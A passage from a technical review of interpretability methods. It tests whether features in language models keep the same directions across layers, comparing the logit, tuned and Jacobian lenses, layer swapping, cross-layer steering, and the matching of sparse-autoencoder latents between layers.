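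A translator can also improve on the logit lens without changing the coordinates much. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) examined the tuned lens in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first third of the layers, its directions for each token had a cosine of about 0.9 with those of the logit lens. When they removed $b_\ell$, a constant that doesn't depend on the input, the two lenses gave almost the same output, so nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage at these depths came from that constant.

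In later layers the tuned lens had the opposite fault and predicted too much. On a prompt where the model has to identify Mars before it can answer "red", the lens gave "red" starting 38% of the way through the network. A map trained to match the output will use any early signal that correlates with it, whether or not the model has computed the answer yet.

Better evidence on frames comes from an experiment in which Belrose and colleagues trained a translator at one layer of Pythia 12B, applied it at another and measured the increase in prediction error. The increase was modest between neighbouring layers and grew as the two layers' activation statistics diverged (its rank correlation with the similarity of their covariance matrices was −0.78). This is consistent with a frame that drifts gradually, although the statistics also change when different features are active. From about layer 5,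 the stream has two coordinates with enormous variance, and translators trained on layers with these coordinates transferred worse to layers without them than the reverse. Some of the increase in error therefore comes from these two unusual coordinates and is little evidence about features in general.

### Using derivatives instead of a trained translator

Gurnee and colleagues proposed an alternative in July 2026. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is built from the derivative of the final stream with respect to the intermediate one. This derivative is a matrix (a Jacobian) that gives the effect of a tiny change in each coordinate of $h_\ell$ on each coordinate of the final stream. They average it over 1,000 prompts, over token positions $t$, and over all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards, because attention can carry a change forward to later tokens:

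$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad \text{J-lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

If $F_k(h)$ is everything that layer $k$ adds, and we ignore movement between tokens, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_\ell}=(I+F'_L)\cdots(I+F'_{\ell+1}).$$

The logit lens replaces this whole product with the identity matrix $I$.

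Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, explains the derivative's advantage over a trained translator in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026), written at Anthropic's invitation. A model processing the concept of basketball will often go on to compute related concepts, and a translator trained by regression learns to predict those from the basketball direction. The derivative only measures what a slightly stronger basketball direction would do on an arbitrary prompt. That change is too small to trigger the further computation, so the related concepts mostly drop out.

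Each row of $W_UJ_\ell$ is a direction for one token at layer $\ell$, called a J-lens vector. Gurnee and colleagues use these vectors to split any activation into two parts. The J-space component is the part that can be reproduced by adding a few J-lens vectors (usually no more than 25) with non-negative weights, and the remainder is everything else.

**Layer range.** The lens produced readable content from about 38% to 92% of the depth of Sonnet 4.5. Before that, its top words were mostly noise, and in the last few layers they switched to the next token. Several statistics of the lens changed at about the same depths, but that could be an artifact of the lens. In an experiment that avoids this problem, the researchers blended the input embeddings of two country names in varying proportions and measured where the residual stream fell on the line between its values for the two unblended names.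 In early layers, its position followed the blend smoothly. From about 38% onwards, it jumped from one country to the other at a threshold.

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache asked for a test of this kind in the first draft of their commentary (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). They wanted to know whether the model has something like the brain's "global workspace", a limited store whose contents many processes can use. The sharp switch supports a boundary at that depth, but it doesn't show whether directions stay fixed in later layers.

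The J-space component explained at most 10% of the variance in activations beyond what random directions explained. For ordinary concept vectors, the median was 6 to 7%.

**Interventions.** To exchange two words, the researchers put their J-lens vectors in the columns of a matrix $V$ and compute the coordinates $c=V^+h$, where $V^+$ is the pseudoinverse. They then swap the two entries of $c$ and write the change back:

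$$h_{\text{new}}=h+V\big(c_{\text{swapped}}-c\big).$$

On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping the unstated "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, swaps of this kind put the intended new answer first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The small J-space component also had most of the effect. For 90 such prompts, the researchers estimated a vector for the intermediate concept from differences of means, without the lens, and split it into a J-space component, which accounted for 10 to 15% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping only the J-space component changed the answer in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28%, and in 6% when the researchers also held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values.

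The same exchange gave weaker results across prompts that asked different things about a country, month, animal or number. It produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 swaps, and in 101 at double strength. Most failures involved words that the lens had barely detected before the swap.

### What the J-lens implies about a shared frame

Each layer has its own J-lens vectors, so these successes show that a word has a readable and effective direction at many layers (the "same effect" criterion), but not that the direction is the same across layers.

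A comparison in the paper's appendix comes closer to testing direction. At every layer, the logit lens represents a token with the vector the final decoder uses for it. The cosine between that vector and the layer's J-lens vector for the same token therefore measures how closely the layer's direction matches the final one. The average cosine was near zero in the first third of the network, rose to about 0.7 between 38% and 58% of the depth, and approached 1 only in the last few layers. The near-zero average is hard to interpret because the early J-lens vectors are confined to a small subspace.

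Gurnee and colleagues also found a long block of middle layers with similar J-lens vectors. But they measured similarity with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which, like Gangloff's similarity tables, compares only how the vectors within a layer relate to one another. The layers could therefore score as similar even if all the vectors rotated together from one layer to the next.

A concept's vectors can also have different effects in different layers. When the model had been told not to mention a concept, suppressing the word depended on the concept's J-lens vectors in earlier layers. Naming the concept depended on the vectors in late layers, but not on the early ones.

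Gurnee and colleagues describe the J-lens as correcting for changes of representation between layers. Nanda notes that versions restricted to a single token position did only slightly better than the logit lens in their tests, and that most of the gain came from including effects on future tokens. So the J-lens's advantage comes mostly from detecting words the model might say later, instead of the next word, and is weak evidence that the coordinates have changed. He adds that the researchers found even the single-position version more readable than the logit lens in earlier layers, a difference their scores may not capture.

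*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) also finds that a small share of position pairs dominates the derivatives. The largest derivatives link a position to itself or involve a few particular tokens, and the paper treats the rest as noise in the average.

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) also argues, with tests on open models, that the method favours directions that grow across layers and stay consistent over nearby text and across contexts. If the method selects for persistent directions in this way, we can't use it to estimate what fraction of all features persist, particularly since it leaves out at least 90% of the variance.

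Outside Anthropic, Nanda reproduced the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, although on some prompts swapping the final answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept. *J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, tried the spider example on the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B. "Spiders" appeared in the J-lens at layer 21, while "spider" appeared in the logit lens only after layer 26. This is the expected order, but the test used only one prompt.

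These reading tests give a false positive when they produce a plausible word that doesn't come from the feature being tested. This happens, for example, when a tuned lens predicts the model's output from correlations. Nanda expects many false positives from the J-lens too, and thinks its errors matter more for interventions, where the researcher adds the error to the residual stream along with the concept.

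The J-lens gives a false negative when a feature is present but never becomes a word. For example, Sonnet 4.5 tracks line length to break lines in the right place, but numbers were essentially absent from the J-lens while it did this on 11 passages. Numbers appeared when the researchers asked the model for the count. Blank readouts in early layers are ambiguous for the same reason. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether those layers hold nothing the model could put into words or hold such content in a form the lens can't read.

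### Deleting, swapping and repeating layers

Running layers in the wrong order tests whether they read the same coordinates without using the vocabulary. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on a million tokens of text. Without retraining the models, they either deleted one layer, so that the skip connection carried the residual stream past it unchanged, or swapped two adjacent layers.

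In the usual order, two layers turn $h$ into $h+F_1(h)+F_2\big(h+F_1(h)\big)$. Exchanging them swaps the subscripts. To first order the two results differ by

$$F'_2F_1-F'_1F_2,$$

where the first term is the second layer's response to what the first one wrote, and the other term is the reverse. The swap is harmless if both responses are small, or if they happen to be equal.

The models kept 72 to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token, but the damage depended on which layer was changed. Deleting or moving a middle layer did little harm. Doing either to the first layer ruined predictions in every model, spreading probability thinly over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers was similarly damaging in some models, but much less so in GPT-2.

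Tolerance of swaps between adjacent middle layers suggests that these layers share a common format. Each layer's weights are fixed, so a layer that has been moved still reads features along the directions it learned. If each layer wrote in a format that only the next layer could read, both swapped layers would receive unreadable input. Lad and colleagues found that swapping middle layers did less harm than deleting them, so the swapped layers were still contributing something useful. If those layers did almost nothing, swapping them would be as harmless as deleting them and would prove little about a shared format.

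Swapping adjacent layers is a lenient test, though, because it moves each layer by only one place. If directions turn by 29° per layer, as in Oskin's small models, a displaced layer's input still has a component of $\cos 29^\circ\approx0.87$ along the direction that layer reads. A model could therefore survive the swap even if its frame turns a long way over ten layers.

The two ends of the network differ because their formats are tied to tokens. Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding that converts raw token vectors into the form the rest of the network uses. Without it, every later layer receives input unlike any it was trained on. Near the output, the model narrows its prediction to particular words. Many neurons there suppress unlikely tokens, and the MLPs write larger vectors. But the failures at the two ends can't be attributed to a change of coordinates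 alone. Deleting the first layer, for example, also removes a computation that no other layer performs.

Repeating a block is a harder test because it gives a layer input from further away. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) ran layers 18 to 22 of Qwen3-8B, then ran them again. On the second pass, layer 18 receives the output of layer 22 instead of layer 17, which is five layers later. At a cosine of 0.89 per layer, a typical concept vector would have a cosine of about 0.56 across those five layers. Accuracy on a set of exam questions still rose. This was the best block found, so the improvement is partly due to selection, but a layer that couldn't read its input should have made the model worse.

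In the same experiments, accuracy collapsed when repeating or skipping layers mixed those from before and after layer 6. Skipping layers past layer 25 had roughly no effect on accuracy. In a 36-layer model, these boundaries are at about 17% and 69% of the depth. The boundaries are at 25% and 70% when measured with Gangloff's concept vectors, and at 38% and 92% with the J-lens. The models differ, and the tests may also be sensitive to different changes, so the evidence for a middle region is stronger than the evidence for any particular pair of boundaries.

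Repeating layers doesn't always improve a model. Lad and colleagues duplicated each layer in blocks of five and improved benchmark scores only when the blocks lay about 80 to 90% of the way through the network. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) found that simple looping made models systematically worse. It attributes this to a change in the scale of the residual stream, which pushes activations outside the range the model normally encounters. Looping could therefore fail even if the layers agreed on every direction.

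Idle layers can cause a false positive, and so can later layers that repair the damage and hide that the moved layer misread its input. The test can give a false negative when the computation depends on the order of the layers. Suppose one layer identifies the spider and the next looks up how many legs it has. Both can use exactly the same coordinates, but swapping them makes the lookup run before the spider has been identified.

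### Adding a direction at a different layer

Layer swaps test the whole stream, but steering can test a single feature. The test takes a feature's vector $v_\ell$ estimated at layer $\ell$, adds it at layer $m$, and compares the effect with that of adding layer $m$'s own vector $v_m$ at the same length. Comparing with the effect of $v_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ would be misleading, because steering works better at some depths than others even with a perfect vector.

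For small additions, the change in some output score is the inner product of the added vector with the score's gradient $g_m$ at layer $m$. The share of the effect that survives the move is then

$$R=\frac{g_m\cdot v_\ell}{g_m\cdot v_m}.$$

The share of the effect that a transferred vector keeps can differ greatly from the cosine between $v_\ell$ and $v_m$. Suppose $g_m=(1,0)$ and $v_m=(0.6,0.8)$. A transferred vector $(0.6,-0.8)$ keeps the full effect even though its cosine with $v_m$ is −0.28, while $(0,1)$ has a cosine of 0.8 and no effect. The drift measurements therefore can't replace this experiment.

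There is little direct evidence beyond Henry's small pilot, which favoured a separate direction for each layer. Gurnee and colleagues' lens comparison tests the question indirectly. A logit-lens vector used at a middle layer is the final layer's direction, while a J-lens vector is specific to that middle layer. On prompts with an intermediate step, removing the J-lens direction changed the output distribution about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as removing the logit-lens direction. Swaps along J-lens vectors also changed the answer substantially more often than swaps along logit-lens vectors in all three Claude models.

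KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change. If these changes were small enough, a factor of two would mean that the final layer's direction kept about 70% ($1/\sqrt2$) of the effect. This estimate is loose because the two lenses also differ in whether they include future tokens, and because removing a direction changes the stream more when the stream has a larger component along it.

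Neither experiment shows how the loss grows with distance between layers. The transfer penalties from Belrose and colleagues do, but only for decoding. Even if a translator decodes a neighbouring layer well, a vector written to that layer may not have its usual effect.

The skip connection can easily produce a false positive. If $v_\ell$ overlaps with the output direction for "spider", adding it at any layer raises the score of "spider" directly, even if no later layer reads it. A better measure is whether the change affects an answer the model has to compute, such as whether the number of legs it gives goes from 8 to 6 when spider is changed to ant.

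The test can give a false negative if the added vector is too weak or is added too late. The residual stream's norm grows with depth, so a vector of fixed length has less influence at later layers, and its length should be scaled in proportion to that norm. A concept also stops having an effect once the model has used it. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping an intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth. Adding the vector for "ant" after the model has looked up the number of legs may therefore do nothing, even if the vector accurately matches that layer's coordinates. Layer $m$'s own vector would fail there too, so the comparison should include it.

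## Matching features between dictionaries trained on single layers

A concept vector can change direction between layers because a feature's direction changes or because a different mix of features is active. An SAE can distinguish these cases because it gives each latent its own direction. But an SAE normally covers only one layer, so following a feature through the network requires training an SAE at each layer and matching their latents. Researchers have found many convincing pairs this way. Unmatched latents are harder to interpret, because a large share of latents also go unmatched between two SAEs trained on the same layer.

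### The procedure

The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so latent 500 at layer 10 has no particular reason to resemble latent 500 at layer 11. Matching starts with a measure of similarity. If latent $i$ at the earlier layer has decoder direction $d_i$, and latent $j$ at the later layer has decoder direction $d'_j$ and encoder direction $e'_j$, the usual choices are:

- the decoder cosine $d_i\cdot d'_j$ (for vectors of length one), which tests sameness of direction and needs only the SAE weights;
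- the correlation between the two latents' activations over many tokens, which tests sameness of inputs and requires running the model;
- the decoder-to-encoder product $e'_j\cdot d_i$, which estimates how strongly the later latent responds to what the earlier one writes, but ignores anything the layers in between compute.

Matching methods also differ in whether latents can share a partner. One-to-one matching uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total similarity, while many-to-one matching pairs each latent with its nearest neighbour. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the two methods matched nearly the same latents between SAEs trained on one layer (overlap 0.978 out of 1). The choice matters more when one latent corresponds to several, because one-to-one matching can pair it with only one of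 them.

A pair then counts as a match if its similarity exceeds a threshold, often a decoder cosine of 0.7. This threshold is strict for layers that are far apart. If similarity decays by a factor of 0.89 per layer, as Gangloff found for concept vectors, a typical direction would fall below 0.7 after four layers. Chaining matches between adjacent layers avoids comparing distant layers directly, but errors accumulate. If 90% of matches are right at each step, only $0.9^5\approx59\%$ of chains are right after five steps.

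Matches need to be checked, and one way is to compare the two latents' explanations, which are short descriptions that a language model writes after seeing the texts that activate a latent. Because explanations describe a latent's inputs, comparing them is a useful check on matches made by direction but adds little to matches made by activation. Another way is to remove the earlier latent's contribution from the residual stream and measure whether the later latent switches off.

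### When direction and activation disagree

Suppose the dictionary at layer 10 has latent A for dogs, with direction $(1,0)$, and latent B for French text, with direction $(0,1)$. At layer 20, latent C has direction $(0.96,0.28)$ and latent D has direction $(-0.28,0.96)$. On six tokens, A and D both have activations $2,1,0,0,0,0$, while B and C both have $0,0,0,2,1,0$.

| Pair | Decoder cosine | Activation correlation | Conclusion from cosine | Conclusion from correlation |
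|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.96 | −0.43 | The dog feature persists | The features are unrelated |
| A and D | −0.28 | 1.00 | The features are unrelated | The dog feature persists in a new direction |
| B and C | 0.28 | 1.00 | The features are unrelated | The French feature persists in a new direction |
| B and D | 0.96 | −0.43 | The French feature persists | The features are unrelated |

One-to-one matching by cosine pairs A with C and B with D, while matching by correlation pairs A with D and B with C. Someone using cosine alone would conclude that the two features had kept their directions, when the model had swapped them. Correlation can also mislead, because A and D could respond to the same words without A influencing D. Removing A at layer 10 helps to test whether it does. D depends on A if it stops activating, and gets its information from somewhere else if it stays active.

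In real models, many causally linked latents have low cosine similarity. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, studied triples of latents in Pythia-160M. Each triple had one latent in the residual stream after layer 7, one in layer 8's MLP output and one in the residual stream after layer 8. They removed the MLP latent's contribution and called the effect strong if the final latent's activation changed by at least two of its standard deviations. The effect was strong in 38,125 of 262,735 triples. In 88% of those, neither of the first two latents had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with the final one.

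A high cosine still made a strong effect more likely. When the MLP latent and the final latent had a cosine of at least 0.7, 70% of triples showed a strong effect, compared with 14.5% overall. In Gemma-3-4B, where the researchers tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked triples, 53.6% of the strong effects fell below the cosine threshold. These results concern causal links between latents, which need not represent the same feature. A latent for "spider" might trigger one for "eight" even if their directions are dissimilar.

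### SAE Match

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, introduced SAE Match, which pairs latents one to one without running the model on any text. It looks for the permutation $\pi$ that minimizes the total squared distance between paired decoder vectors:

$$\sum_i\|d_i-d'_{\pi(i)}\|^2=\sum_i\|d_i\|^2+\sum_i\|d'_i\|^2-2\sum_i d_i\cdot d'_{\pi(i)}.$$

The first two sums on the right are the same for every pairing, so the best pairing is the one with the largest total inner product. The full method adds similar terms for the encoder. Using only the decoder weights worked about as well as the full method, but using only the encoder weights worked poorly.

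The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection for its Gemma 2 models. They are JumpReLU SAEs, so each latent $i$ has its own activation threshold $\theta_i$. SAE Match "folds" these thresholds into the weights by multiplying each decoder vector by $\theta_i$ and dividing the encoder weights and bias by it. The SAE's output stays the same, but the decoder part of the objective now maximizes

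$$\sum_i\theta_i\,\theta'_{\pi(i)}\cos(d_i,d'_{\pi(i)}).$$

Folding can change which features are matched. Suppose features A and B at the earlier layer have thresholds 1 and 5, and features C and D at the later layer have thresholds 5 and 1. If A–C and B–D have cosines of 0.8 and the other two pairs have 0.7, matching without folding picks A–C and B–D. After folding, those pairs score $4+4=8$, while A–D and B–C score $0.7+17.5=18.2$ and are picked instead. Balagansky and colleagues motivate folding by the growth of the stream's norm with depth. But multiplying every threshold at a layer by the same factor wouldn't change which pairing maximizes this sum. Within the decoder term, folding affects the matching by favouring pairs whose thresholds are similarly high or low for their layers.

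The researchers tested the matches on Gemma 2 2B by having GPT-4o mini compare the explanations of paired latents. It made about 1,600 comparisons along 100 paths of 16 layers. Folding raised the rate of agreement. For paths starting at layers 10, 12 and 20, similarity in meaning declined gradually but remained substantial for about five layers.

Before layer 10, almost no pairs had the same meaning. Balagansky and colleagues attribute this mainly to the dictionaries. In the first five layers, the average number of latents active on a token (L0) varied between 59 and 141 from one SAE to the next, but it stayed between 68 and 83 for most of the rest of the network. Choosing SAEs with more similar L0 values made the matched latents better at predicting the next layer's residual stream.

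They also used the matches to skip a layer, by encoding the stream at one layer, relabelling the latents according to the matching, and decoding them with the next layer's SAE. From layer 10 onwards, this did little harm to the model's predictions, but reusing the earlier layer's reconstruction without any matching did at least as well. This result is therefore mostly evidence that the stream changes slowly, and only weak evidence that the matches are correct.

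### Latents that pass through, combine or specialize

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, matched by activation instead. They ran GPT-2 small on 10 million tokens and compared each of the 24,576 latents at one layer with every latent at the next, about six billion pairs in all. Besides correlation, they measured how often two latents were active together as a share of the times either was active (Jaccard similarity), and two quantities that have a direction:

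$$\text{necessity}=P(\text{earlier active}\mid\text{later active}),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=P(\text{later active}\mid\text{earlier active}).$$

A latent counted as passing through if its correlation with some latent at the next layer was at least 0.95. A latent for the word "panic" passed through from layer 0 to layer 5, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99. But by this standard, more than half of the latents appeared or disappeared at each layer, and up to 80% did in later layers.

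These figures depend heavily on the threshold, which was set by a rough method. A researcher looked at random pairs of latents, judged from GPT-3.5's explanations whether they meant the same thing, and adjusted the threshold until it separated equivalent pairs from merely similar ones. Some of the explanations were wrong. For example, one latent was explained as "padding or cushioning" but detected the words "pad" and "pads". Errors like this make equivalent latents look different, which would push the threshold up and exaggerate how many features disappear.

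A feature might also seem to disappear because the next layer's SAE fails to reconstruct it. Balcells and colleagues looked for missing features in that SAE's reconstruction error and found no sign of them. But they searched only along each feature's old direction, so they could have missed a feature whose direction had changed.

Some latents resembled logical combinations of earlier ones. A layer 2 latent for Estonia was almost never active unless two layer 1 latents were, one for places in the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. Each had a necessity of at least 0.999, so both were active at least 99.8% of the time that the Estonia latent was. A logical AND also requires the Estonia latent to be active whenever both earlier latents are, which necessity doesn't measure. If two latents each almost guarantee a later one, the later one resembles an OR of the two,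 but it might also be active without either of them.

A feature can become more specialized in a later layer. For example, a layer 2 latent detected "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, while a related latent at layer 4 detected only evidence in court.

To test for causation, the researchers removed earlier latents and measured the change in later ones. The average effect increased with all four similarity measures, though the trend was least clear for Jaccard similarity. The test can miss a cause when two earlier latents supply the same information, because removing either one leaves the other in place.

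### Tracing a latent back to attention and the MLP

In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of latents that have no counterpart at the previous layer. They used separate SAEs for the residual stream, the MLP output and the attention output. For each latent in the residual stream after a layer of Gemma 2 2B, they found the highest decoder cosine similarity with any latent in each of the MLP output, the attention output and the previous layer's residual stream.

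If only the previous layer's residual stream contains a close match, the feature was probably carried over. If the MLP or attention output also contains one, that component probably modified the feature. If only the MLP or attention output contains a close match, that component probably created the feature. If there is no close match, cosine similarity can't be used to trace the feature's origin. Repeating the search backwards through the layers gives a graph of the feature's ancestors, which the researchers call a flow graph.

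They checked these categories on four datasets, taking five tokens from each of 250 texts. For each active latent, they recorded which of its best matches were also active. In the first six layers, many latents had no active match or only one in the previous stream. From about layer 16, carried-over latents became more common, and after layer 18 fewer new ones came from the MLP.

The causal test covered layers 6, 12 and 18, using five tokens from each of 35 texts and up to 25 active latents per token and layer. For each latent, the researchers subtracted a matched predecessor's contribution and checked whether the latent switched off. Removing the closest match switched the latent off much more often than removing a random choice from the top five. Removing all five gave different results from removing only the closest, mainly when a predecessor in the previous stream was active alongside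 one in the MLP or attention output. Removing one predecessor had less effect when others were also active. This test is fairly easy for carried-over latents to pass, because they have similar directions to their predecessors, so subtracting the predecessor directly weakens the latent's signal unless the layer restores it.

Laptev and colleagues then used the graphs for steering. They chose ten latents related to physics, found related latents at other layers, and weakened them all while the model continued a sentence about theoretical physics. This suppressed the topic better than weakening only the original ten, and the result depended less on the exact steering strength. Strengthening related latents at many layers promoted a topic more strongly but could make the text less coherent. These results show that flow graphs find latents on the same topic, but not that those latents represent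 the same feature.

### Two dictionaries for the same layer disagree

These methods all depend on each layer's dictionary being a reliable list of what the layer contains. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training two SAEs on the output of the same MLP in Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same eight billion tokens in the same order. They differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights. Only 42% of latents were shared, meaning that matching by encoder and matching by decoder both paired the latent with the same one in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

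For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the overlap was 30%. Even with nine SAEs trained on the Pythia MLP, about 35% of the latents in any one SAE had no counterpart in the other eight. Overlap fell with larger dictionaries and more active latents, and rose with longer training. SAEs with a sparsity penalty overlapped more than top-k SAEs.

Some unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One detected abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and the other SAE had no similar latent. If the two SAEs had come from adjacent layers, a researcher could naturally have concluded that the feature disappears between those layers.

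Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 top-k SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and required a decoder cosine of only 0.7 to count two latents as a match. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most latents reappeared in nearly all runs or nearly none. The latents that rarely reappeared were active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, versus 0.44% for stable latents) and tended to detect punctuation or word fragments. Removing them did much less damage than removing stable latents, even when the researchers removed four times as many.

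The unstable latents differed from run to run, but together they covered much the same subspace. One SAE might have latents at 0° and 90° in a plane, while another has them at 45° and 135°. The best matches then have a cosine of only 0.71, even though both pairs span the plane. With more dimensions, the cosines can be much lower. Comparing subspaces instead of individual latents would detect this agreement.

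In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that, in five models, dictionaries trained from different seeds shared 47 to 63% of all latents, but only 5 to 11% of the 50 whose removal did the most damage. Across the whole dictionary, more important latents were still slightly more reproducible, so the apparent conflict with the finding that stable latents matter more is confined to the top of the ranking.

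They trace the reversal to massive activations, a few extremely large values that can put up to 99.9% of the stream's variance along a single direction. A top-k SAE limits how many latents are active but not how large their activations are. It can therefore build this direction from many partly aligned latents whose other components cancel, and the set differs between seeds. Removing one of these latents breaks the cancellation, which makes it look important. Training the SAE without this direction, then adding the direction back to the output, raised sharing among the top 50 latents to 73–99.5% in the affected models. Sharing across the whole dictionary stayed at 44–68%, so most of the disagreement between seeds has another cause.

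Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, and they think SAE Match's positive results on Gemma probably depend on this. If several dictionaries fit the data equally well, a shared seed could lead the SAEs at neighbouring layers to the same one. Balagansky and colleagues found that latents with the same index at adjacent layers generally didn't match, so the seed didn't fix each latent's index, but it may still have made the SAEs easier to match. The same concern applies to the flow graphs, which mostly use Gemma Scope too.

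### Feature splitting and training data

Dictionaries also divide features at different levels of detail. In feature splitting, several specific latents in a larger SAE replace a general one in a smaller SAE. Suppose layer 10 has one latent for dogs, while layer 11's dictionary has one for pet dogs and another for working dogs, each covering half of the cases. If the activations are all 0 or 1 and dogs are rare, the correlation between the general latent and either specific one is about $\sqrt{1/2}\approx0.71$. With a threshold of 0.95, the dog latent would count as having disappeared, even if the model passed the feature along unchanged.

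In this example the necessity is 1 and the sufficiency is 0.5. A model that developed more specialized features at layer 11 would give the same numbers. The move from "evidence" to "court evidence" in GPT-2 could therefore be splitting rather than a change in the model's features, especially since the random seed alone can change which latents a dictionary contains. One could test this by training more dictionaries on the earlier layer and checking whether any has a latent for court evidence.

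A related problem is absorption, where a specific latent activates in place of a more general one on some inputs. Paulo and Belrose describe a latent for words starting with L that may not activate on "lion" because another latent covers that word. If this happens at one layer but not the next, the correlation between the two layers' L latents falls, even though the model still represents the first letter at both.

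The share of latents that match also depends on the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of latents had a strict match in the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Reconstruction came close to the reference much earlier, so an SAE can reconstruct the stream accurately before its latents have settled.

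The choice of training data also affects the result. Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on a deliberately diverse selection of activations usually had latents that were easier to describe, but reconstructed the stream less well than SAEs trained on a random sample. An SAE also can't learn a latent for a feature that its training text never activates. Dictionaries for different layers should therefore be trained on the same text. Otherwise, a difference caused by the data could be mistaken for a difference between layers.

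### A same-layer baseline

Training at least two SAEs with different seeds at every layer, using the same dictionary size, L0 and data, gives a baseline for comparisons between layers. The fraction of latents that match between two SAEs from the same layer is the match rate to expect if the model changed nothing between layers. SAEs compared across layers should also have different seeds, since a shared seed could raise their match rate above the baseline.

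Suppose 60% of latents have a match in another SAE trained on the same layer, and 45% have one in an SAE trained on the next layer. Of the 55% with no match at the next layer, the change of layer accounts for only 15 percentage points, because 40% of latents have no match even within their own layer. If the latents with no match within the layer also have none at the next, about $45/60=75\%$ of the latents that do have a match within the layer persist.

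The baseline needs to be measured at both layers, because Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained with different seeds overlap less in the early layers and in the last layer. With enough SAEs, one can also estimate how often each latent reappears across runs, as Gerasimov and colleagues did, and follow only the latents that nearly every run finds. If such a latent has no counterpart in any of several SAEs at the next layer, the model probably has changed how it represents the feature. The finding that 50 to 80% of GPT-2's latents appear or disappear at each layer lacks such a baseline, so it probably overstates how much the model changes.

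### Training neighbouring dictionaries to correspond

Another approach is to align the dictionaries during training. Crosscoders learn one set of latents for several layers together. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) keeps a separate dictionary for each layer but trains its latents to predict the next layer's latents.

The method first encodes the stream at layer $t$ as latents $z^{(t)}$ and decodes them into a prediction of the stream at layer $t+1$. The next layer's encoder, which training has already fixed, turns this prediction into latents $\hat z^{(t+1)}$. Training then minimizes

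$$\|\hat z^{(t+1)}-z^{(t+1)}\|^2,$$

where $z^{(t+1)}$ comes from the real stream. The last layer's latents learn to reproduce the model's output distribution, and training works backwards from there. Before this stage, each dictionary learns to predict the next layer's stream directly with 64 active latents, which the second stage reduces to 32.

Kaneko and colleagues compared the method with seven others on eight models. For each latent, they computed the decoder-to-encoder products with all latents at the next layer and measured what share of the total, ignoring signs, went to the five largest. They also measured how well a linear map could predict the next layer's encoder scores, using $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect prediction. These are the results for GPT-2 Large:

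| Method | What it learns to do | Share in top five | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared encoder | Use the same encoder at every layer | 0.207 | 0.286 |
| SAE | Reconstruct one layer | 0.231 | 0.313 |
| Top-k SAE | Reconstruct one layer with a fixed number of latents | 0.272 | 0.335 |
| Transcoder | Predict an MLP's output from its input | 0.295 | 0.361 |
| End-to-end SAE | Preserve the model's final output | 0.327 | 0.345 |
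| Cross-layer transcoder | Predict the MLP outputs of several layers | 0.344 | 0.397 |
| Crosscoder | Reconstruct several layers together | 0.374 | 0.424 |
| Sparse-to-sparse | Predict the next layer's latents | 0.545 | 0.600 |

The researchers acknowledge that these scores partly measure what their method trains for, but their controls rule out some simpler explanations. Assuming that the stream doesn't change between layers gives an average $R^2$ of 0.323 across the eight models, compared with 0.587 for sparse-to-sparse learning. Giving GPT-2 Large the same extra training without the sparse target leaves the top-five share at 0.314.

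Some other evidence doesn't depend on the training objective. One language model described 50 latents and their strongest successors, and another judged that the two expressed the same concept in 72% of sparse-to-sparse pairs, 48% of end-to-end SAE pairs and 2% of random pairs. When the researchers steered sentiment and truthfulness while holding the total change in output equal, sparse-to-sparse learning had the largest effect in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task.

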